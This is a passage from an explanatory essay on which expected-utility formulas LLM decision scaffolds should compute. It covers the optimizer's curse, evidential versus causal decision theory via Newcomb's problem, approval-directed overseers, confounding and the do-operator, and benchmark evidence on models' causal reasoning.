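| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard deviations of the error | Overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
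| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

If ten options are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. The overestimate does harm when the code compares the winner with an option whose value it knows. Suppose the agent finds ten possible fixes for a slow server, each of which would make things worse by 0.5, while leaving the server alone is worth 0. If the errors in the utility estimates have a standard deviation of 1, at least one fix will look better than doing nothing about 97% of the time, and the best-looking fix will seem to be worth about +1.

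Errors also do harm when they are larger for some options than for others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal points out that a more uncertain option can rank above a better one through noise alone. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. The first box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label shows the true number plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Those labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. An agent that trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

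The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation before choosing, which moves it toward a common mean. If the true values have mean *m* and variance τ², the estimate is *V* and its error has variance σ², and both follow normal distributions, the corrected estimate is

*m* + (*V* − *m*) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

For the boxes, the difference between two dice has a variance of 66.5, and the nine labels have a variance of 71.5. Real differences between the boxes account for only about 5 of the 71.5, so the multiplier is 5 / 71.5, or 0.07. The labels average 48.6, so the label of 60 shrinks to 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4 = 49.4. That is slightly less than 50, so the agent takes the box with 50 coins.

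When every option has the same error variance and the same prior, shrinking the estimates leaves their order unchanged. It still corrects the comparison with doing nothing and gives the user a more realistic estimate of what to expect.

Choosing the prior is the hard part, as several readers objected under the same article. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) found in simulations that shrinking works very well when the assumed mean is right. As the true values move away from that mean, it shrinks the estimates too much, until using the unadjusted estimates can be better. An agent that has only compared minor fixes would shrink its estimate for a very good one too much.

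The error variance is uncertain too. A scaffold can estimate it by asking the model for the same utility several times, but this misses any error that all the runs share, so the code will shrink the estimates too little. An agent that keeps logs can do better by comparing its past estimates with how the chosen options turned out.

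## Choosing which expected-utility formula to compute

The server agent's code uses the same state probabilities for patching as for waiting. This works when the states are "attackers try to exploit the flaw" and "they don't", because patching doesn't affect whether they try. The model might instead list "break-in" and "no break-in" as the states and give "break-in" a probability of 0.08.

| Action | Break-in (0.08) | No break-in (0.92) | Expected utility |
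| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch now | −210 | −10 | −26 |
| Wait | −200 | 0 | −16 |

Waiting then has the higher expected utility at any probability of a break-in, because patching is 10 worse in both columns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the mistake with a student who doesn't study because he decides that studying is wasted effort whether he passes or fails. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely, just as the table leaves out that patching prevents break-ins.

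The designer can repair the calculation by choosing different states or by letting the probabilities vary with the action. The two repairs give the same answer for most decisions, but when they don't, the designer has to take a side in a long-standing dispute about rational choice.

### Savage's formula and Jeffrey's

The formula in the server's code, Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*), comes from the statistician L. J. Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* appeared in 1954.

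*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes this approach as one in which states lie outside the decision-maker's control, an action turns each state into a consequence, and only the states have probabilities. Its main advantage is that a single forecast serves every option, but someone has to find suitable states first. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in an adequate table to be independent of the acts. "Attackers try the flaw" meets this requirement and "break-in" doesn't, but the code will run the same calculation with either.

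The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), let the probabilities depend on the action:

EEU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*a*, *s*).

Here P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of the state given the news that the agent takes action *a*. The sum is the *evidential expected utility*. If the states are "break-in" and "no break-in", the probability of a break-in is 0 given patching and 0.08 given waiting. Patching is then worth −10 and waiting −16, the same values as in the original calculation.

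The best argument for using Jeffrey's formula in a scaffold is that the result doesn't depend on how the model divides the possibilities into states. Gallow gives this as a general rule for this kind of value in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. A model may list different states on each run, but the code will still get the same totals as long as the model's probabilities and utilities are consistent. The drawback is that the model has to answer more questions, because it must give a separate forecast for each action.

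The best objection to the evidential formula is that an act can be evidence of a state without influencing it. In *Causal decision theory* (1988, first published in 1981), Lewis accepts that the formula usually gives the right answer, but argues that it sometimes recommends "managing the news", which means acting to get good news about something one can't control.

### Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor

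The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

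| Action | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Given the news that the agent takes one box, the box is full with probability 0.99. Given the news that it takes both, the probability is 0.01. With utility equal to dollars, the evidential expected utilities are

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
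- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

*Causal expected utility* uses the probabilities of the outcomes that the action would bring about. The agent can't change what is in the box, so the probability *p* that it is full is the same for both actions. Taking only that box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever *p* is.

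The formulas disagree even when the predictor is much less accurate than this. The evidential formula favors taking one box whenever the probability of a full box is over 0.001 higher conditional on taking one box than conditional on taking both. A predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time meets this condition.

The argument for taking one box is that nearly everyone who does so leaves with $1 million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000. Causal theorists accept this. Stalnaker (1980) holds that it is rational to take both boxes and then bet that the million isn't there. He favors taking both because the box's contents are already fixed, so doing so adds $1,000 either way.

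In Newcomb-like problems, where the agent's choice is evidence about something it doesn't cause, an auditor who compares a causal scaffold's expected utilities with its actual results could mistake a correct calculation for a badly wrong one. With *p* = 0.5, the scaffold will record an expected utility of 501,000 for taking both boxes, although the agent should expect only 11,000 once it has made that choice. The scaffold needs a second calculation to forecast its own results.

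Some evidential theorists deny that their formula favours taking only one box. Huttegger illustrates their idea with an agent whose finger tickles whenever the box is full. Once the agent has noticed whether its finger tickles, its choice gives it no further evidence about the box, so the evidential formula also favours taking both. Ellery Eells and Jeffrey argued that an agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires can make its choice uninformative in the same way, because whatever the predictor detected must have influenced the choice through those beliefs and desires.

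Brian Skyrms found a problem with this defence. In his model, an undecided agent sees that its choice is strong evidence about the box and leans towards taking one box. As it becomes more certain of what it will do, the choice becomes weaker evidence, until taking both looks better. The agent can end up stuck between the two options, at the point where the gap in probabilities is exactly 0.001. Huttegger changes an assumption about how deliberation works and gets models in which the agent does reach the causal answer, but the conflict remains when the agent expects to carry out its choices imperfectly.

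A scaffold seems well suited to the tickle defence because it logs its beliefs and utilities as numbers, which the code could treat as evidence. But if those numbers determine the output, the other action has probability zero. The probability of a full box given that action is then undefined, so the code can't compute the action's expected utility with Jeffrey's formula. A designer could allow a small chance that the scaffold takes the other action by mistake, but would then need to decide what that mistake would be evidence of.

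### Formulas for what an action would cause

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the observation that a rational person who faces a major decision asks what would happen if she performed each act. Their formula, which follows a suggestion of Stalnaker's, is

CEU(*a*) = Σ P(if the agent did *a*, *o* would happen) × U(*o*),

with the sum running over the outcomes *o*. In Newcomb's problem, "if the agent took both boxes, it would get $1,001,000" is true exactly when the box is full, so its probability is *p*.

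The formula assumes that there is always a fact about what would happen. Gallow gives the example of a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If nobody tosses the coin, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. In that case, "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false, so both have probability zero and the formula values the bet at zero instead of −$99.50. Code can catch this error by checking that the probabilities for each action add up to 1. It shouldn't just rescale them, because a low total may mean that the model took "would" to require certainty.

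Lewis avoids the problem by listing *dependency hypotheses*. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* quotes his definition of these as maximally specific claims about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. His formula is

CEU(*a*) = Σ P(*k*) × U(*a*, *k*),

where *k* runs over these hypotheses. A hypothesis can include chances, such as "if you took the bet, the coin would have a 50% chance of landing heads". The formula has the same form as Savage's, but it restricts what can count as a state.

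For the server, one hypothesis is that attackers will break in only if the agent waits. Another is that they will break in whether it waits or patches, through a second flaw. If each has a probability of 0.04, waiting still carries an 8% risk and is worth −0.08 × 200 = −16. Patching is worth −10 − 0.04 × 200 = −18, so the agent should wait. The agent can't work this out from the 8% alone, because it also needs to know how much of that risk patching would remove.

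Lewis thought that the causal theories differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. Rabinowicz recalls in *Letters from Long Ago* that he found this too generous and published a paper against it in 1982. Gallow proves that the main versions give the same values under certain assumptions, including that there is a fact about what each action would lead to. For most scaffolds, the choice between versions matters less than the wording of the question put to the model. "If the agent took one box, would it be full?" invites the answer "Yes, because the predictor would have seen that coming." Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that people who explain the causal theory through counterfactuals may have to accept something much closer to the evidential theory. Skyrms handled the ambiguity by specifying that everything the choice doesn't influence stays fixed, and a prompt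 can do the same.

A sharper objection comes from *Causal Decision Theory is false*, in which Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition *P*.

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 is better in both columns. But *P* states that past causes have already determined that Suzie will take Bet 2. If she is certain that the past determines her choices, she is sure to win $1 with Bet 2 and to lose $1 with Bet 1. The causal formula still gives Bet 1 the higher expected utility, because nothing she does now can affect the past. A human can doubt that her choices are determined, but that doubt isn't reasonable for the last step of a program that applies a fixed rule to recorded numbers. A causal theorist could try to resist such a case by separating legitimate from illegitimate ways of spelling out certain decision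 problems, as *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* does.

### One formula, two answers

Putting Savage's formula in the code doesn't settle which action the agent takes, because the result can depend on how the model lists the states. In Newcomb's problem, if the model lists them as "the box is full" and "the box is empty", the formula uses the same probability of a full box for both actions, and the code takes both boxes. If the model instead lists "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", the same formula takes only one box, provided the predictor is reliable enough.

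| Action | Predictor right (0.99) | Predictor wrong (0.01) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | 990,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | 11,000 |

The same code now takes one box. The payoffs and the predictor's accuracy haven't changed, and the arithmetic is correct both times.

Both lists of states can be said to meet the requirement that states be independent of acts, depending on what "independent" means. Evidential theorists call a state independent if learning which act was chosen doesn't change its probability. "Right" and "wrong" qualify, because the predictor is right with probability 0.99 whether the agent takes one box or both. "Full" doesn't, because its probability is 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both. Causal theorists call a state independent if the act has no influence on it. By that definition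 "full" and "empty" qualify, but "right" and "wrong" don't, because if the box is full, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong.

| Possible state | Does news of the act change its probability? | Can the act influence it? | Who accepts it as a state? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers try the flaw | No | No | Both |
| There is a break-in | Yes | Yes | Neither |
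| The box is full | Yes | No | Causal theorists |
| The predictor is right | No | Yes | Evidential theorists |

The scaffold can ask the model these two questions about every state it lists. If both answers are "no" for every state, Savage's formula can be used under either theory. If only one answer is "yes", the code should switch to the formula that the designer chose in advance, or at least record that the result depends on the choice of formula. The check relies on the model answering correctly, but without it the model can choose between the two theories just by naming the columns of a table, and nothing in the log will look unusual.

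The evidential formula is easier to enforce here. Jeffrey's sum is 990,000 for one action and 11,000 for the other with either list of states, so the designer needs only consistent conditional probabilities. Lewis's formula works only if the states are dependency hypotheses, so the model must first judge correctly what the action can influence.

### Choosing an output for the whole procedure

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may have been right because it ran a copy of the agent's code. *Policy-level expected utility* takes this into account by evaluating what would happen if the agent's decision procedure gave a certain output wherever anyone runs or predicts it:

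PEU(*d*) = Σ P(*o* would happen if the procedure's output were *d*) × U(*o*).

The best-known theory of this kind is functional decision theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues for it using the philosopher Arif Ahmed's counterexample to the causal theory, which the paper takes to show that the causal theory's dependency hypotheses leave too much out. If the predictor ran the agent's code, an output of "one box" would have led the predictor to fill the box with probability 0.99. Taking one box therefore has an expected utility of 990,000 and taking both has an expected utility of 11,000, as in the evidential calculation.

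The two formulas differ when the correlation has another source. Suppose the predictor looks only at which of two companies built the agent. Nearly all of the first company's other agents take one box, and nearly all of the second's take both, though all of them run different code from this agent. If the agent doesn't know who built it, taking one box may be strong evidence that it came from the first company and that the box is full, so taking one box has higher expected utility under the evidential formula. Taking both has higher expected utility under the policy-level formula, because a different output from the agent's procedure wouldn't change who built it.

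The main argument for policy-level reasoning is that an agent does better if it has a procedure that benefits it when others predict it. The drawback is that the agent may have to give up money it can see, as in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it expects the agent, on seeing the money there, to leave the $1,000 in the other box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent that would leave the $1,000, but takes both boxes when the large one is empty, expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that always takes both boxes expects $11,000.

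Once the agent sees the million, however, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. The evidential and causal formulas then favor taking both. The best objection to the policy-level formula is that it has the agent give up $1,000 when it has nothing left to gain by doing so. Defenders of the formula can reply that agents who would take the $1,000 seldom see the million.

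Oesterheld (2019) also notes in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that ordinary causal graphs can't represent the link between an agent and its copy, because their choices remain dependent even when one knows the source code they share. One proposed solution adds a node for the output of the abstract algorithm, with an arrow to each system that runs it, but someone still has to decide which systems those are. In a scaffold, the procedure also includes a language model, which may return different numbers on two runs of the same code.

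### Which formula existing scaffolds use

DeLLMa uses Savage's formula, because Liu and colleagues define its forecast so that it doesn't depend on the action chosen. This suits choosing crops and making small investments, but in Newcomb's problem DeLLMa's choice would depend on which factors the model listed.

If the model listed both the box's contents and the predictor's success as factors, DeLLMa would treat them as independent and combine them into four states. Pairing these with the two actions gives eight scenarios, four of which are impossible, such as one in which the box is full, the predictor is right and the agent takes both boxes. The model would then have to rank scenarios that can't happen. A designer could look for such scenarios as a sign that a supposed state depends on the action.

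UtilityMax is harder to classify. Marom uses Jeffrey's notation for the quantity to maximise, E[U | A = *a*], which is the expected utility given that the model's answer is *a*. But in his influence diagram the answer is the only node without incoming arrows, so nothing in the diagram influences both the answer and the outcomes. Learning the answer therefore gives the same probabilities as setting it from outside, and evidential and causal expected utility are equal within the diagram.

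This is harmless in Marom's film test because the probability that a film is a comedy doesn't depend on whether the model recommends it, so the condition "given this answer" only identifies the film. Newcomb's problem doesn't fit in the diagram, because the predictor's evidence about the agent influences both the box and, through the agent's character, its choice, and the diagram allows no arrow into the answer. A designer who followed the template anyway would ask for the probability that the box is full given the answer "one box", receive 0.99 and get the evidential result.

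The model also bases its estimates on what it has read, not on the diagram, and in that text actions and outcomes often go together for reasons the diagram leaves out. Marom advises replacing vague goals with observable events that training data describes consistently, such as "the user opens the app at least three times in the next week". That makes the question clearer, but a model may still estimate that a discount makes people use the app less if companies mostly send discounts to customers who are about to leave.

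### When the agent and its overseer use different formulas

A scaffold can contain two decision procedures, one in the code that scores the options and one in whatever uses the scores to pick an option. Oesterheld studies a similar arrangement, the *approval-directed agent*, which chooses actions to maximise a score from an overseer. He uses it as a model of reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The overseer can use either the evidential or the causal formula to estimate how much utility an action achieved, and the agent can use either one to work out which action will earn the highest score.

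What the overseer sees determines whether the agent's choice depends on its own formula or the overseer's. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the overseer sees how much money the agent made and scores the agent only on that, so the overseer's formula makes no difference. A causal agent takes both boxes because that adds $1,000 to whatever is in the other box, and an evidential agent takes one.

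In the other version, the overseer sees only the agent's choice. An evidential overseer scores taking one box at 990,000 and taking both at 11,000. A causal overseer that assigns a probability of 0.5 to the box being full scores them at 500,000 and 501,000. The agent can affect its score only through its choice, so causal and evidential agents both take the action with the higher score.

| What the overseer sees | Overseer's formula | Evidential agent | Causal agent |
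| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The money | Either | One box | Both boxes |
| Only the choice | Evidential | One box | One box |
| Only the choice | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |

Oesterheld concludes that a designer who wants the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices should have the overseer assign scores before observing anything new about the world. He notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. His proof covers single decisions by agents known to use one of the two formulas. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues later studied how reinforcement-learning algorithms themselves behave in Newcomblike problems.

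The code in an expected-utility scaffold is like the overseer that sees only the choice, because it scores each option before anything has happened. If the agent takes the option with the highest score, the formula in the code determines the choice. If the scaffold gives the scores to a model as advice, with an instruction to earn as much money as possible, the case is closer to the first version, and the model's own reasoning can determine the choice.

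Oesterheld also assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, but a scaffold's code has only the information the model reports. Suppose the code applies Gibbard and Harper's formula and prompts the model for the probability that the box would be full if the agent took one box, and then if it took both. If the model answers 0.99 and 0.01, the code will calculate expected values of 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, and will take one box even though its designer chose the causal formula.

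## Asking the model what an action would cause

In Newcomb's problem, code that applies a causal formula can still choose one box if the model reports the wrong kind of probability. The model can do the same in ordinary decisions without a predictor, where it is an error under both causal and evidential decision theory.

### Seeing a choice and making one

Suppose an agent runs a small firm and is deciding whether to hire a consultant for a fee of 2. Failure would cost the firm 100. The agent has records of 1,000 similar firms, half of which were in financial trouble. Of the troubled firms, 80% hired a consultant, compared with 20% of the healthy ones.

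| | Firms | Failures | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Troubled, hired | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Troubled, did not hire | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Healthy, hired | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Healthy, did not hire | 400 | 20 | 5% |

Consultants went with fewer failures in both groups. But 122 of the 500 firms that hired one failed, or 24.4%, while only 60 of the 500 that didn't hire failed, or 12%. If the model reports these two frequencies, the code will calculate

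- hire: −100 × 0.244 − 2 = −26.4
- don't hire: −100 × 0.12 = −12

and the agent won't hire. This is a mistake, because the firms with consultants did worse only because most of them were already in trouble. Hiring a consultant doesn't put a firm in trouble, so the right calculation keeps the mix of troubled and healthy firms at half and half for both options:

- hire: −100 × (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02) − 2 = −18
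- don't hire: −100 × (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) = −22.5.

The first pair of numbers comes from *seeing* which firms hired, and the second from working out what *doing* it would change. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, writes the second kind of probability with a "do":

P(failure | hire) = Σ P(failure | hire, *t*) × P(*t* | hire)

P(failure | do(hire)) = Σ P(failure | hire, *t*) × P(*t*),

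where *t* is either "troubled" or "healthy". The formulas differ only in their weights, which are 80 to 20 in the first and 50 to 50 in the second. Trouble is a *confounder* here, a common cause of the action and the outcome.

The two probabilities can be much further apart than this. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof for a case in which a hidden cause turns both X and Y on or leaves both off, and X has no effect on Y. Someone who sees that X is on can be certain that Y is on too, but turning X on by hand does not change the probability that Y is on.

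Counterfactual questions are harder still, because they ask what would have happened in a case that has already turned out some other way.

| Question | Answer from the records |
| --- | --- |
| How often do firms that hire a consultant fail? | 24.4% |
| How often would firms fail if all of them hired one? | 16% |
| A troubled firm hired a consultant and failed. How likely is it that it would have failed anyway? | Anything from 0% to 100% |

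Suppose that of 100 troubled firms, 30 would fail with a consultant and 40 would fail without one. The 30 could all be among the 40, or the two groups might not overlap at all. Even a perfect experiment couldn't settle this, since no firm can both hire and not hire. The agent needs only the two failure rates to choose whether to hire. To judge afterward whether the consultant was to blame for a particular firm's failure, it needs to know whether that firm would have failed anyway.

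### An evidential agent hires the consultant too

Evidential decision theory would not normally produce the −26.4. Jeffrey's formula also uses probabilities conditional on the act, but these are the agent's own probabilities given everything it knows, and an agent that runs a firm normally knows whether the firm is in trouble. If the firm is in trouble, hiring is worth −30 − 2 = −32 and not hiring −40. If it isn't, hiring is worth −2 − 2 = −4 and not hiring −5, so the evidential agent hires in both cases.

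In the records, hiring was evidence of trouble because managers knew how their firms were doing and reacted to it. An agent that hasn't seen the accounts can't react to them, so its own choice should leave the probability of trouble at 50%. The evidential formula then gives −18 for hiring and −22.5 for not hiring, the same as the causal one. It would favour not hiring only if the agent's choice were fairly strong evidence, for instance if hiring raised the probability of trouble above about 57% and not hiring lowered it below 43%.

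The accounts play the same role as the tickling finger in Newcomb's problem. In the general tickle reply, the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires plays that role.

Skyrms objected that an agent can get stuck partway through deliberating, at a point where both options look equally good. Huttegger answers that such an agent has no reason to stop thinking there. Its choice is still evidence about what is in the box, so it can still learn by examining its own attitudes. As it does, the link between its choice and the box's contents weakens a little more, and taking both boxes becomes the better option.

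This works only if the agent's attitudes contain all the evidence. Huttegger calls this condition *integrity*. An agent acts with integrity if its choice depends only on its beliefs, its utilities and a decision rule that it accepts as correct. If a predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does, the agent's choice can remain evidence about the box however long the agent deliberates. Huttegger quotes a similar objection from Lewis. Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent never faces a Newcomb problem, but wanted a theory that also covers agents who are influenced by something besides their beliefs and desires, or who can't tell how strong these are.

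Huttegger replies that one should compare the two theories at their best, which is reasonable in philosophy, but a designer has to use the model as it is. Suppose the owners of troubled firms write more anxious instructions, and an anxious tone makes the model more likely to recommend a consultant, though the model never mentions the tone. The recommendation is then evidence that the firm is in trouble, and the model's stated beliefs leave that evidence out. Having code make the choice from logged numbers helps, but somebody still has to interpret the numbers, because a stated probability of 0.6 might mean that the firm is in trouble or that the owner writes nervously.

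The reply also has a limit that more self-knowledge doesn't remove. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extended Huttegger's model to problems in which each option looks worse as the agent becomes more certain of choosing it. In the standard example, a man must choose a city to hide in, and Death, who predicts such choices well, is already waiting in the city he expects the man to pick. Khan found that, under a plausible account of the tickle, the model gives no settled answer.

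### Tests of causal questions

The best-known test of whether language models can tell these questions apart is CLadder (2023). Each question describes a causal graph in words and gives some probabilities, and the model must answer yes or no. The questions cover seeing, doing and counterfactuals. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), GPT-4 originally got 70.4% right overall when it reasoned step by step, and 62.1% on the counterfactual questions.

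Current reasoning models regularly score above 90%, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, give good reasons to ignore these scores. They generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the text. It got 87% right without any causal reasoning. Many questions about an action's average effect can be answered by comparing two of the given probabilities and checking whether the question contains the word "increase" or "decrease". In the consultant example, this shortcut means comparing 24.4% with 12%, which gives the wrong answer.

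They also removed the background and the causal graph from the questions, which lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. With all the probabilities removed, the models still scored at least 11 points above chance. Sensible guesses from the variable names might explain some of this. One of GPT-5.2's results is harder to explain that way. The model answered a question about hard-working people correctly in all 100 runs, but got nearly every run wrong when the researchers deleted the word "hard".

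On CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names, leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models learned CLadder's patterns from copies in their training data. That would explain the difference between the two scores, but it is odd that models capable of so much other formal reasoning all failed, so the questions or the scoring may also be at fault.

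These tests give the model information that an agent would have to find for itself. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder gives the graph and the numbers in the question, so it tests only whether a model can carry out the inference. An agent that receives the records of 1,000 firms is not told that trouble is a confounder.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, measured how much such a warning matters. They built 75 simulated datasets around mistakes such as Simpson's paradox, the reversal between groups and totals in the consultant example. Each question had five versions. The easiest named the confounder and included an instruction to adjust for it, while the hardest only asked whether the treatment affects the outcome. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 60.7% on the easiest versions and 17.8% on the hardest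 when it answered directly from the data. The scoring may exaggerate the drop, because the easy versions also specified which statistics to report. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, but newer models may still depend on hints.

In a small experiment in the same study, models judged whether a drink was good or bad for health. The drink was called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", and the data showed it to be either beneficial or harmful, which made four cases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial in all four cases, so each model was right in two.

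The most recent evidence is better for the models, but only when someone else poses the question. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) let agents observe a simulated system, experiment on it and sometimes run code. In one part of the test, the questions named the effect to estimate, and nine of 17 models answered at least 96% correctly in their best set-up. In another part, a production system had lost output, and the agent had 15 experiments to find the cause among about 25 controls and recommend a repair. To pass, it had to recover at least 90% of the possible improvement and explain the cause. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the simulated systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best at the questions but almost never managed a repair.

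This is a strict test, because the designers assigned the controls' effects at random and background knowledge could not help predict them. An agent that maintains real servers can use what it has read about servers. But the gap between the two parts still matters for a scaffold, because a fixed list of questions leaves the model only the easier part, while the designer does the harder part by writing the list.

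Open-ended counterfactuals have no right answer to check a model's answer against. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, and scored whether each answer kept to the premise and connected its steps. GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.6 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.1. A common failure was to drift back to the world as it is. The judge was GPT-5.4, which might favour models from the same company, and part of the score measured whether the text supported each causal link, not whether the link was true. Drift of this kind would still harm a scaffold, because a model imagining the firm without a consultant may, halfway through its answer, start reasoning about the firm with one.

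### When the model reads its own choice as news

A language model's own earlier choices can mislead it, just as other people's can, because it produces text by predicting what comes next from the text so far, which includes those choices.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random and predicts what it will find. In the records, whoever opened box 1 found the prize, so the model predicts a prize with certainty. It would be just as certain if it had picked box 2. The correct probability treats the pick as an intervention, which reveals nothing about where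 the prize was:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

They also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert in the records pulls the best arm 60% of the time. If a model pulls arm 3 at random and treats this as the expert's choice, it raises its probability that arm 3 is best from 20% to 60% before seeing whether the arm pays out. In the three 20-round runs shown in the paper, the model that treated its own actions as evidence settled on a wrong arm twice, while the model that treated them as interventions found the best arm every time. Three runs can only illustrate the problem, but the mathematics behind it is general.

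For the firm, the danger comes after the agent has hired the consultant, when the log in its prompt includes "hired consultant". If the agent then asks the model for the probability that the firm will fail, the model may raise its probability of trouble from 50% to 80%, because most firms in the records that hired a consultant were in trouble. Its estimate of failure would then rise from 16% to 24.4%. The agent might sell equipment to prepare for failure, even though failure is no more likely than before.

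Ortega and colleagues describe a related mistake in planning methods that assume success and infer which action came before it. In the firm's records, 818 firms survived, and 440 of those had not hired a consultant. A model that imitates survivors would hire only 46% of the time, even though hiring lowers the risk for both troubled and healthy firms. A prompt such as "You are the manager of a firm that came through the crisis" might lead a model to make this mistake.

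It is unclear how often current systems make this error. Ortega and colleagues based their argument about language models on theory and did not test one. They add that the error is negligible when the rest of the text reveals the hidden fact, as it would if the prompt included the firm's accounts. Developers now train models partly on the results of the models' own actions, which may teach the models to treat their own choices differently from other people's.

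### Options the agent is certain not to take

The evidential formula has another difficulty with the agent's own actions. A conditional probability is normally a ratio,

P(failure | don't hire) = P(failure and don't hire) / P(don't hire),

and if the agent is certain to hire, the ratio is 0/0. This is the difficulty that the tickle defence ran into when code determines the choice. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is deciding what to do can assign probabilities to her own options at all. Huttegger assumes that she can.

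In practice, the code gets the conditional probability directly from the model instead of computing the ratio, and the model will give a number even when that probability is undefined. A reply of 0.12 looks normal in the log, but it most likely applies to other firms.

Huttegger fills the gap by requiring that conditional probability behave the same way for an act with probability zero as for a very improbable one. For a scaffold, we could imagine that the agent very occasionally makes a mistake and doesn't hire. The value then depends on when these mistakes happen, however rare they are.

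| Rate of mistakes | Chance of trouble, given a mistake | Value of not hiring | Value of hiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same in troubled and healthy firms | 50% | −22.5 | −18 |
| Four times as high in healthy firms | 20% | −12 | −18 |

In the second row, the formula recommends the option the agent was certain not to take. Making the mistakes a thousand times rarer does not change the recommendation, because only the ratio between the two rates matters. It is hard to see what could determine that ratio for software that has never made such a mistake.

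The causal formula avoids the problem because it uses the proportion of troubled firms and the failure rates within each group, which can come from data on other firms even if this agent always hires a consultant. But if every troubled firm in the records had hired one, the records would not show how often troubled firms fail without a consultant, and the model would have to estimate that rate.

### Wording, graphs and experiments

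The easiest remedy is to word the question as an intervention. The question "A firm hired a consultant. How likely is it to fail?" is about firms that chose to hire. The code could instead use "Suppose a coin toss decides that this firm will hire a consultant, and nothing else about the firm has changed. How likely is it to fail?" In this version, hiring doesn't depend on whether the firm was already in trouble.

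Code can check whether the model reasoned correctly about the coin toss. It can prompt the model for the probability of trouble once without the coin toss and once after it. The two answers should agree, because a coin can't change what was already true. It can also prompt the model with both versions of the main question. In this example the answers should be about 24% and 16%, and identical answers would suggest that the model had failed to account for the confounder. These checks cover only the logic of the answer, which still depends on the model's judgments about which facts stay fixed, what a consultant would do for the firm and how much that would help. The experiment with the drink suggests that a reassuring name can influence such judgments.

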